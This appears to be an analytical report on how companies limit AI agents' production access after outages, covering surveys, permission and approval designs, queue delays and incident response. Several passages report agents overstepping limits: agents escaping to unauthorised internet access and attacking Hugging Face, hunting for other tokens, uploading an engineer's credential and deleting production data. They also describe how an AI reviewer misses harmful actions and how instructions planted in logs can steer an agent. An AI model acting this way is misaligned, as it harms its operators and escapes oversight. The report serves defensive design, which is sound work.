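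A rule based on how important a system is probably suited these outages better than a rule based on AI use. Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders on 5 March as on 2 March. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, although some press coverage linked both outages to them. If that incident was the 2 March outage, as NDTV's account suggests, extra review of only AI-assisted work would have missed the change that caused the larger loss. But the 5 March change had bypassed an existing process. A second reviewer does not help if engineers can skip the review, so the automated check may have been the most useful of the three requirements.

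Restricting an agent's access would not have prevented the wiki error, because the tool only gave advice and a person acted on it. The remedies are an accurate wiki and systems that limit how far one wrong change can spread. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

The ninety days after the meeting would have ended in early June, but there appears to be no public account of whether Amazon then lifted the requirements, kept them or replaced them with the promised safeguards. There also seem to be no public figures on how much the reset slowed engineers down or how many faults it caught. Amazon continued to promote AI. In October, Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, published a memo urging engineers across the company who had not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so as soon as possible. The memo is no evidence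 that the reset has ended, because a company can promote a tool and still check its results closely.

### Halts at two AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic imposed stricter limits in autumn 2026, but on the research systems where they train and test models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that an agent under test gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and running its most capable ones. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. In October, Anthropic took the narrower step of cutting live internet access in its internal evaluations.

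A halt is easier to justify in a laboratory, where it delays research, than at a software company, where halting operations agents during an outage may prolong the outage for customers. OpenAI's experience also shows that how well a halt protects depends on the repairs made during it. The company had already paused training for two weeks in late July, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it announced better security and monitoring, but the next escape came a month later.

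### Whether companies are keeping people in the loop

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has surveyed its readers and panel members on how companies test agents and how much they let agents do unsupervised. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that caution increased sharply between July and August 2026.

| Answer | July | August |
|---|---|---|
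| Allow some production changes on automated tests alone, or are building towards it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on buying AI | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

All three rows cover only organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The 56% combines 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were still building towards allowing them.

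The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations that deployed agents. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026). If a similar share of them worked at organisations that deployed agents, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 13 points, so the 19-point fall is probably not due to chance alone.

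The drop may still come from a difference in who answered. The respondents were separate, self-selected groups, so the figures do not track the same companies over time. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Plumb points out that the share also fell within that group, so this difference cannot explain the whole drop. But the two samples could differ in other ways, such as industry or company size.

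Another result in the same survey gives reason to suspect that they do. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. Large companies rarely take up software that fast, though Plumb reads the rise as growing adoption. The main figure has also changed direction. Machine Learning Times reports that in VentureBeat's June survey, two-thirds allowed unreviewed deployment or were building towards it, though this may be a share of a different group of respondents. On those numbers, willingness rose in July and then fell below its June level in August, and one more survey could easily reverse the direction again.

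It is also somewhat unclear what respondents had in mind. Plumb writes about agents that deploy code or system changes, while the June description refers to "deploying agent changes", which could mean new versions of the agents themselves. A company might let an updated support agent go live after automated tests but never let an agent change its database settings.

Respondents had reasons for caution. In August, 61% of those whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed testing and then failed customers in the previous year. At these companies, automated tests alone did not catch every serious fault. Like the incident surveys, this one counts companies with at least one failure, so it does not give the share of tested systems that failed.

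Companies in the Harness survey appear less cautious. Manual approval gates were the most common control on releasing changes to agents, at 42%, followed by automatic rollback to the earlier version, at 39%. Only 26% used canary deployments, in which a new version goes to a few users first. These figures also concern changes to agents rather than actions by agents. Among organisations that release such changes to production, 42% had no fixed standard for approving them. Most of that group relied on reviews whose criteria varied, and 11% of all releasing organisations had no formal process. Harness recommends one repeatable standard, automated or manual, and sells software that could apply it. The advice is still sensible, because a company that judges each change afresh cannot easily tell whether a failure has made it stricter.

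### Limits that engineers set for themselves

Engineers also restrict agents without waiting for a company rule. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Large majorities were also more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when its access had clear limits.

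More than half (56.1%) said they would never grant root access, which is full control of a computer. Only 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files, though 69.2% were less likely to allow it. A likely reason is that deleting a file can be part of an ordinary task, and an engineer with a backup can undo it, while root access covers everything on the machine, including any safeguards that run there. Even more, 61.7%, said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Companies that treat read-only access as the safe option may still expose such data, because production logs and databases often contain it.

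Some interviewees also ruled out production or cloud environments. But the study mainly covers coding agents on engineers' own machines, and the researchers recruited through their contacts, social media and Reddit, so the percentages may not hold for people who run large production systems.

On a busy day, engineers may also approve requests they say they would refuse. About a third of respondents (33.6%) admitted they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. A company that wants to keep agents from getting root access should remove the permission rather than rely on each engineer to refuse.

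Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in a smaller study, *From Preventive to Reactive*. They interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them complete security-related coding tasks with an AI assistant. Some had started restricting their agents' permissions on their own initiative, without formal guidance from their employers. Bappy and colleagues considered this effective, but whether it happened depended on the individual developer. Two engineers on the same team could therefore give the same agent very different access, and a company that has never written a policy may already have many restrictions it does not know about.

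Neither study shows that engineers set these limits because an agent had failed. Salerno and colleagues dropped a survey question about unexpected agent behaviour after a trial, because the fixed answers were too narrow. Many engineers would also refuse root access to a new colleague who had caused no failures.

### Do failures lead to restrictions?

Failures have clearly led some companies to impose restrictions. OpenAI named the September incident as the reason for its pause, and Amazon introduced peer review for production access after the December 2025 interruption at AWS. Amazon's retail reset also followed outages, although the company says AI played a small part in them. These cases don't show how common the reaction is, because the press reports new restrictions at large companies but usually not decisions to carry on as before.

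Failures also lead to changes that leave the agent's access alone, such as Railway's delay on deletions and Grigorev's separate backups.

Surveys offer little evidence that companies in general tighten control after a failure, and one suggests the opposite. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, on the July survey, found that organisations whose agents had passed testing and then failed customers were the most likely to be removing people from deployment decisions. They were moving faster towards autonomy even though they trusted automated tests less. The headline of Renascence's summary puts the share at 85%, but the article does not explain how VentureBeat calculated it.

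This does not show that failure makes companies bolder, because companies that give their agents more freedom have more chances to see one fail. Companies with ambitious plans for agents would then report more failures and more autonomy, even if each failure made their managers somewhat more careful. Similarly, respondents in August reported both widespread failures and a greater wish to keep human approval, but Plumb says the data does not establish why they had become more cautious. News about other companies' agents is one possible reason. By 18 August, OpenAI had announced new security measures after the Hugging Face attack.

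The Harness survey has a similar gap. It found that 87% of organisations had experienced at least one agent-related security event in the past year, and 58% reported more production incidents per 100 changes since they began deploying agents. Even if every organisation with a manual approval gate had also had a security event, fewer than half of those with an event would have reported a gate. So events like these do not reliably lead to approval gates. Harness does not say how many gates came after an event, and a company might have responded with some other control. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), supported by the data-security company Rubrik, reports that 98% of organisations had had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Yet 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern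 them.

The most direct evidence that failures lead companies to withdraw agents comes from customer service. The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. Sinch also asked why, which the VentureBeat and Harness results do not cover. The most common reason was exposure of customer data, followed by false statements or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company could not work out what had gone wrong.

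These agents talk to customers and may have no permission to change a production system, so the 74% figure cannot be applied to operations agents. A rollback can also mean returning to an earlier version, which does not restrict the agent. Digital Journal notes that the rate was higher, at 81%, among organisations with the most mature governance. Those organisations may run more agents or riskier ones. They may also be better at noticing faults and withdrawing agents, in which case a high rollback rate is partly a sign that their controls work.

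## Setting permissions and approval rules

A company that limits its agents without banning them has to put those limits into settings that its systems enforce. It needs to be able to distinguish agents from engineers in its logs before it can restrict the agents, and it has to decide which actions are dangerous before it can require approval for them.

Companies have no agreed standard to copy. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report that a group of more than 20 experts from industry, government and research ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security. (One of the authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, as the paper discloses.)

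Podala Narasimha (2026), an independent researcher, sets out a detailed design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* for limiting agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. The limits must hold even if an attacker has taken full control of the agent, for example by planting an instruction in a log that the agent reads. Such limits also catch mistakes, because they stop an action whatever the reason for it.

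### Identity and credentials

The first step is to give each agent its own account. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) presents NIST's case for treating identity as the foundation. An account alone does not determine what an agent may do when it acts for someone else, and OpenAI advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for. Podala Narasimha's approach checks the permissions of both the agent and the person who made the request. The agent presents a temporary token that names them both, and it can do only what both are allowed to do.

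Checking both the agent's permissions and the employee's before each action would have helped in the December 2025 interruption at AWS, where Kiro had the permissions of an engineer whose role was too broad. The deletion would have failed unless Kiro's own account also allowed it. The double check also prevents a junior employee from using an agent with broader permissions to do something the employee may not do.

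The second step is to separate the credentials for test systems from those for production. The PocketOS agent was working on a test system when it found a token that could delete production data. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent never handles such tokens. It sends requests through a gateway, a program that checks them and forwards them to the tools, which hold the credentials. The agent has no direct connection to the interface that controls the cluster.

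A small company that doesn't want to run a gateway can still limit each token to one environment, keep production tokens out of files that a coding agent can read, and set tokens to expire so that a forgotten copy soon stops working.

### A rule for each class of action

Once the company knows which agent is acting, it can sort actions by risk. Podala Narasimha uses four classes and applies a different rule to each in development, staging and production.

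| Class of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read logs, metrics or settings) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (suggest a change or do a trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Approval required |
| Destructive (delete something) | Approval required | Approval required | Forbidden |

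At the online shop, the agent could read the checkout page's response times and propose more memory for the delivery program without asking anyone. It would need approval to change the memory setting. To delete an unused program in production, it would have to submit a written change for a person to review and accept, and separate deployment software would then carry out the deletion.

Letting an agent read production logs automatically can still expose the sensitive data in them, so Podala Narasimha has the tools remove tokens, keys and personal data before they return a result.

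The name of an action is often not enough to classify it. Kubernetes can run several copies of a program, and an agent may need permission to change the number when traffic rises. The same permission lets it set the number to zero, which switches the program off. Kubernetes's ordinary permission system cannot allow the first change and forbid the second. Podala Narasimha adds rules based on the requested values, so that the agent can raise the number from three to ten but never set it to zero.

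Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, offer a more general form for such rules. Each request states who is acting, what the action is, what it affects and under what circumstances. They write the evaluation as

Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ)

where *q* is the request and Π the company's set of rules. The result has two parts: a decision *d*, such as allow or deny, and a set of duties Γ, such as obtaining approval or writing a log entry. The second part is useful because many sensible rules are neither a plain yes nor a plain no. The shop might allow its agent to restart checkout on condition that an engineer approves and the support team gets a message. Raghav and colleagues work for SuperAgentX AI, and their proposal is for companies that run many kinds of agent. For one agent with ten possible actions, a table like the one above would do.

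Podala Narasimha enforces the most important rules twice. The gateway first checks each request, taking into account who made it and why. Kubernetes then checks the change again before applying it. The second check has less context, but it still works if the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway.

### Approval for one exact action

In this design, the gateway holds a request that needs approval until a person reviews it. The reviewer sees who made the request, the reason for it, the exact values, and the result of a trial run listing what would change. The gateway also computes a hash, which is a fingerprint of the tool and the values. The approval is valid only for a request with that hash, and it expires. An agent approved to restart checkout therefore cannot use that approval to restart payments, or to restart checkout again the next day.

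Podala Narasimha describes how this would work for an alarm about errors on a checkout page. One agent reads the logs and metrics and passes a summary to a second agent, which plans the repair. The second agent never reads the raw logs, so an instruction hidden in them is less likely to influence it. The second agent proposes a restart, and the gateway holds the request until the on-call engineer approves it. Kubernetes then checks the request once more before the program restarts. Every step goes into one record.

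The fingerprint's weakness is that the same command can delete different things. In Alexey Grigorev's case, an approval tied only to the wording of `terraform destroy` would have covered the production database as well. The trial run helps because it lists what the command would delete. An expiry time helps too, since less can change in ten minutes than in a day. Terraform can also save the plan that a person reviewed and block it if the list has changed since.

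### Limits, backups and records

The next step is to limit how many systems one action can touch. Podala Narasimha's design grants each agent permissions in named sections of the cluster, never write permissions across all of it. Many small changes can still do a lot of damage in one section, so the design also limits the number of changes in a given period, the number of tool calls and the money spent. In a VentureBeat survey, 21% of companies could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). These companies may find it equally hard to stop an agent that repeats a harmful repair.

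Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker. In one example, an agent keeps restarting a program whose real problem is a failing database, and each restart makes the incident worse. An automatic stop, known as a circuit breaker, ends the loop and hands the incident to a person. It triggers under any of three conditions:

- The agent has repeatedly failed to repair the same thing.
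- The rules have repeatedly refused the agent's requests.
- A change has not improved the measurement that raised the alarm.

The paper does not specify how many failures should trigger the stop. A low number interrupts good repairs that need a second attempt, while a high one lets the damage continue. The third condition is also hard to set because some repairs take several minutes to show up in the metrics.

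A company also needs a way to switch the whole agent off. In this design, one rehearsed procedure revokes the agent's credentials, shuts down its program and cuts its network connections. Mascellino reports that only 32.2% of respondents in the EMA survey could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and that 54.5% needed hours.

Backups need their own protection, which the Kubernetes design mostly does not provide. The design keeps a history of configuration changes, so an engineer can restore an earlier memory setting, but that history does not contain customers' orders. The company still needs to protect those orders with delayed deletion and with separate backups under an account that no agent can use. The company should also give the agent's database login no permission to delete tables, because Kubernetes does not inspect commands that run inside a database.

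The last step is to record everything. Podala Narasimha links the original request, the agent's tool calls, the approval and the resulting change in one trace, which an investigator can follow from the alarm to the damage. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action. Records matter most where nobody approves actions beforehand, since they may be the only way to learn what an agent did.

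### What remains untested

Podala Narasimha proposes this design but does not test it. The paper does not measure how many harmful actions the rules stop, how much they slow the agent down or what they cost. It works through four hypothetical failures and rates which control should stop each kind of threat. It leaves experiments to future work, including measuring how many approvals each incident needs and how long those approvals take.

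The sample rules also show how easily enforcement can differ from the written policy. The table allows deletions in development and staging with approval, but the sample Kubernetes rule refuses them everywhere. That rule covers running programs but not storage volumes, which are what PocketOS lost. It also applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, although the tools that make the changes have accounts in another. Podala Narasimha calls the samples illustrative and says elsewhere in the paper that the rules should cover the tools' accounts too, but a company that copied the sample unchanged could believe it had protection it lacked. Before relying on any such rule, the company should attempt a forbidden action on a test system with the agent's real credentials and confirm that the system refuses it.

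### Borrowed and shared credentials

Rules attached to an agent's account have no effect when the agent uses a different account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes entries from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. One agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeager agents that try to help but go further than the user intended. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly, which suggests that companies should expect agents to find any credential they can access.

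Many agents also start with more access than they need. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that 94% of respondents to the EMA survey were confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never. A leader may sincerely think a broad role suits an agent with many tasks, but the agent then has every permission in that role during each task, as Kiro did.

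Unused agents are a related problem. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, companies in the same survey had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. Many had given the pilots production access and credentials and had not fully cleaned up afterward. An expiry date on each credential would solve most of this problem, even if no one remembered the pilot.

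If three agents share an account's credentials, the logs cannot show which of them deleted a file. The account also needs the combined permissions of all three, and nobody can switch one off without stopping the others. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, based on a June 2026 survey of 107 organisations with more than 100 employees, reports that 69% let at least some agents share credentials. It also compares how often organisations with and without shared credentials had a security incident or a near-miss.

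| Credentials | Organisations | With an incident or near-miss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some agents share | 74 | 47 | 63.5% |
| Every agent has its own | 22 | 9 | 40.9% |

VentureBeat concludes that companies should give every agent its own identity. This is good advice for the reasons above, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The smaller group has 22 organisations, so chance alone would produce a gap this wide between 5% and 10% of the time. Companies with many agents are also more likely to share credentials and to see something go wrong. A company with separate accounts may detect more incidents than one that cannot tell its agents apart, in which case the true gap would be wider.

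Separate accounts and enforced permissions also don't stop an agent from misusing access that it legitimately has. Isolation reduces some of this risk by running the agent behind a barrier that keeps it away from other systems. In VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*, 65% of companies enforced agents' permissions, 18% isolated their high-risk agents, and 8% did both. So fewer than half of the companies that isolated agents also enforced permissions. An isolated agent that manages the orders table can still delete it, so isolation is not a substitute for enforced permissions, though some of these companies may regard it as one.

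### Approvals given out of habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and says that people stop paying close attention over time. The acceptance rate alone does not prove inattention, because a careful user would also accept 93% of the requests if that many were harmless. Salerno and colleagues provide stronger evidence in their survey of engineers, a third of whom admitted to becoming less careful.

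As users gain experience with an agent, they more often let it run without approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

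Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, though it notes that some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to their taste. Watching can work well for code, because a developer can reverse a bad edit, but it works badly for a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. The data come mostly from software development, so they do not show how on-call engineers behave when an agent asks to change a live system.

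A company can measure how attentive its approvers are by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse, with the action blocked so that approving it does no harm. The share they refuse estimates *f* in the previous section's rule for when an approval gate is worth having. The company can also ask for approval less often by requiring it only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared irreversible. Claude classified each action on its own, and operations work may contain more deletions than the sample as a whole, but this gate would still interrupt people far less than a gate for every action.

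### One agent reviewing another

Another way to reduce prompts is to let a second AI model decide which actions to stop. Anthropic built this into Claude Code as "auto mode". Reading files and editing code inside the project need no review. A model checks most other actions, including commands and requests to outside services, against rules on matters such as deleting data, disabling logs and releasing software to production.

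The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also withholds the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders those blocks. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and prompts a person. If no one is available, the session ends.

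Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

| Check | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check almost eliminates needless interruptions, but more than doubles the share of harmful actions that get through. The sample has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

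Whether a 17% miss rate is good enough depends on what the reviewer replaces. Anthropic calls the reviewer a large improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but no replacement for careful human review of "high-stakes infrastructure". If an agent attempted six harmful deletions a year, the reviewer would miss about one on average, which is too many for the shop's orders table. Using the same reviewer for restarts and memory settings could spare an engineer most of the day's routine requests at very little risk.

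Approving one exact action also avoids the reviewer's most common error, because nobody has to infer whether an earlier, vaguer request covered it. The shop could combine the methods by forbidding its agent to delete anything in production, requiring an engineer to approve changes to checkout and payments, and letting the AI reviewer handle changes to minor programs.

### How long requests wait

Any action that goes to a person has to wait for one. Suppose that one reviewer at the shop takes 10 minutes per request, and so can clear 6 an hour. If requests arrive at an average of 5 an hour, the reviewer can keep up, but the average time from request to approval is 1 hour. At 5.7 requests an hour it is 3 hours 20 minutes. The formula is

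average time to approval = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in requests per hour. So 1 / (6 − 5) gives 1 hour, and 1 / (6 − 5.7) gives 3.33 hours. The delay arises because requests come in bunches. A reviewer who has nothing to do for half an hour cannot save that time for the busy hour that follows.

The formula comes from a standard model of queues with four assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
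- Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones.
- One reviewer handles the requests in order and does no other work.
- The queue has been running long enough to settle into a stable pattern.

Real waits can be shorter or longer than the formula predicts. They would be shorter if every review took exactly 10 minutes. They would also be shorter if the queue started empty each morning, because a nearly overloaded queue takes days to settle. Waits grow longer when reviewers have meetings and other duties, or when an incident causes several agents to submit requests at once.

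| Requests per hour | One reviewer, varying review times | One reviewer, exactly 10 minutes each | Two reviewers sharing one queue, varying times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 5.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 13 minutes |

A second reviewer removes nearly all the waiting, but at 5 requests an hour the two would have nothing to review most of the time, and engineers on review duty have other work to do. Taking a few requests out of the queue requires less staff time. If the shop stopped requiring approval for one kind of minor restart and arrivals fell from 5.7 to 4.7 an hour, the average would drop from 3 hours 20 minutes to 46 minutes. Sorting actions by risk therefore speeds up approval of dangerous requests too, because they no longer wait behind harmless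 ones.

Reviewers are also strongly tempted to hurry. A reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each request instead of 10 can clear 12 an hour, and if requests arrive at 5.7 an hour, the average turnaround falls to under 10 minutes. The company would see a much faster queue and might not notice that the reviews had become worse.

Requiring two approvals doubles the review work. If agents submit five changes an hour and each needs two 10-minute reviews, reviewing takes 100 minutes of work every hour, which is more than one person can do. With exactly two reviewers, both have to check every change. A request takes an average of 1 hour to get through each reviewer, including waiting time, and the change can't proceed until both have finished. A rule like Amazon's two-person review is practical for a limited set of important systems, but it could easily overwhelm a team that applied it to every change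 by an agent.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions reduces the number of requests, but there can still be more than one reviewer can handle. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a company whose agents take 625 actions an hour would generate 5 requests an hour. At 10 minutes each, these would take one reviewer 50 minutes. If the agents took twice as many actions, the reviewer's backlog would grow by about 4 requests every hour.

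### DORA's findings on formal approval

Companies argued about approval rules long before they had AI agents. DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations build and release software, compared ways of approving changes. The main finding in its *Streamlining change approval*, which still relies on DORA's 2019 report, is that approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, slows delivery. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production.

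The result agrees with earlier work by the same programme. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, found that organisations with external approval delivered changes more slowly, deployed less often and took longer to restore service after a failure, and that their change fail rate was no better (quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*). According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

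According to DORA, slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them together. A large release is more likely to contain a fault, and the fault is harder to find among many changes. An agent can cause the same problem by putting twenty changes into one request, since the reviewer must then accept or reject all of them together. Limiting the size of each request would prevent this.

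These correlations do not prove that the approval boards caused the poor results. A bank with old, fragile software may release slowly and insist on a board. Another organisation may have introduced formal approval because too many of its changes were failing. If its failure rate is now similar to that of organisations without a board, the board could have helped.

Some approval gates are consistent with the findings. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, supported by automatic tests, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. Having an on-call engineer approve the restart of a program they know well fits that advice, but having a central committee approve every agent's actions does not. Companies are most likely to make approval heavier just after an agent has caused damage, but DORA specifically warns against responding to production failures this way because it expects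 that to make matters worse.

One reply to DORA is that its findings date from when people wrote the changes, and that agents now produce many more. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, although this counts projects and not changes. If a team goes from 5 changes an hour to 15 and the same proportion fail, it has three times as many failures. Engineers may also understand an agent's change less well than one they wrote themselves, so a colleague's quick review could catch less than it did in 2019.

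The larger volume of changes is a good reason for stronger checks, but not for a central review board. If each review takes 10 minutes, 15 changes an hour would need two and a half full-time reviewers, and more if changes required a second approval. Only automatic checks can keep up with that rate, and they free people to examine the few changes that could do serious harm.

Agents also complicate segregation of duties, the rule in many approval systems that someone other than the author must approve a change. An engineer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it has controlled the change from beginning to end, and may review it with the same mistaken assumptions that went into the request. The rule may still appear satisfied, because the agent wrote the change and a person reviewed it. For a high-risk change, a company should therefore count the engineer who requested it as an author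 and ask someone else to approve it.

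## Keeping incident response fast under restrictions

Waiting for approval does the most harm during an outage, when customers cannot use the service until someone repairs it. How much a restriction slows the repair depends on which part of the work people must do instead of the agent.

### The parts of time to restore

Time to restore has five parts, and different restrictions lengthen different parts.

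| Part | What happens | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software notices the fault and raises an alarm | Usually no restriction, because alarms do not need an agent |
| Diagnosis | Someone works out what broke and why | Taking away the agent's read access, or making it too narrow |
| Decision | Someone chooses a repair | An approval gate, and even more so a rule that requires two approvals |
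| Action | Someone carries out the repair | Taking away write access, if a person is slower at making the change |
| Checking | Someone confirms that the service works again | Taking away read access |

The first step that needs a person may also be delayed, because at night the on-call engineer has to wake up, find a laptop and sign in.

Diagnosis is often the longest part of incident response. tianpan.co's *AI in the SRE Loop* (2026) describes an engineer who wakes at 3 a.m., spends 20 minutes working out what broke, and spends another 20 choosing a runbook (written instructions for a known fault). The repair might then take 5 minutes. The article suggests AI could save 38 of the first 40 minutes. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

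### One outage under four arrangements

Suppose checkout at the online shop fails at night. Counting from the alarm, assume that:

- the agent needs 14 minutes to diagnose the fault, while an engineer working alone needs 45 minutes to diagnose it and choose a repair;
- the repair takes 3 minutes and checking takes 5, whoever does them;
- the engineer needs 10 minutes to respond to a call, and 5 minutes to read the agent's diagnosis and decide;
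- the diagnosis is correct.

| Arrangement | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent diagnoses and repairs the fault alone | 14 + 3 + 5 | 22 |
| An engineer decides, and is ready when the diagnosis arrives | 14 + 5 + 3 + 5 | 27 |
| An engineer decides, but gets the call only after the diagnosis | 14 + 10 + 5 + 3 + 5 | 37 |
| The agent has no access | 10 + 45 + 3 + 5 | 63 |

Removing the agent's write access adds 5 to 15 minutes to incident response, and removing its read access as well adds another 26 to 36. A company that switches off the whole agent because of one bad change therefore also loses the larger time saving, which comes from read access.

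The shop can save 10 minutes by calling the engineer as soon as the alarm fires, so that the engineer wakes up while the agent investigates. But then every alarm, including false ones, wakes someone.

For a familiar fault, write access can save more time than read access. Suppose the agent recognises the fault in 2 minutes and the usual repair takes 8. An engineer who is called at once takes 10 minutes to join, then needs 5 minutes to recognise the fault without the agent, or 1 minute to approve the repair if the agent has already diagnosed it. Restoring checkout takes 10 minutes if the agent acts alone, 19 if the engineer must approve the repair, and 23 with no agent. Read access therefore saves 4 minutes, and write access saves another 9, mostly by removing the wait for the engineer.

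Read access that is too narrow can also waste time by leading the agent to the wrong cause. An engineer who waits for that diagnosis, rejects it after 5 minutes and starts again will restore checkout after 72 minutes, 9 minutes later than with no agent. Starting a separate investigation at minute 10 would avoid this delay.

### Investigating with read-only access

Amazon's Kiro, the coding agent involved in the December 2025 interruption at AWS, also investigates incidents in its own service, with read-only access to AWS accounts. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs the service uses Kiro for this work.

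At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because answers from one of the AI models that Kiro offers were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started a Kiro session. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It found that the fault affected customers, narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity-scaling problem, and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read this and decided whether to escalate or address the bug.

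The agent works from 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation. It keeps only an index of them in context and opens the full playbook that matches the ticket. It also searches an archive of past investigations and sends simpler lookups to faster, cheaper models. When a question is ambiguous, it sends the question to models from three different companies and looks for more evidence if their answers differ. Every claim in the diagnosis links to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check a doubtful claim without repeating the whole investigation.

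A week earlier, another model had seemed short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to a record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the separate server groups that handle requests. It then used read-only credentials to test whether those groups had unequal quotas, and the test exposed a bug in another system that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same work, but not across dozens of accounts during an incident on a weekend night.

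The agent cannot change resources in the AWS accounts, so a person has to make any repairs there. Engineers review any new playbook it drafts after an unusual incident. It can write to other tools, and it posts its findings to tickets. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and Somarouthu says an approval gate can cover the rest.

That percentage is partly a result of the restriction, since an agent with read-only access to the main system will mostly read. It is also a poor guide to where the risk lies, because an investigation may need hundreds of queries while the repair needs a single command that could do all the damage.

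The account shows that an agent can do useful triage without write access to the system it investigates, but it is weaker evidence about speed. Somarouthu works on the product, chose the incident as an example, and gives neither an average diagnosis time nor the share of diagnoses that were wrong. The investigation took 13 minutes and 35 seconds and left two possible causes open, and Somarouthu does not report when answers stopped stalling. The team's system for storing corrections has also failed, once accepting whatever text was waiting. Because the agent receives stored corrections in every later investigation, a wrong one could mislead it many times.

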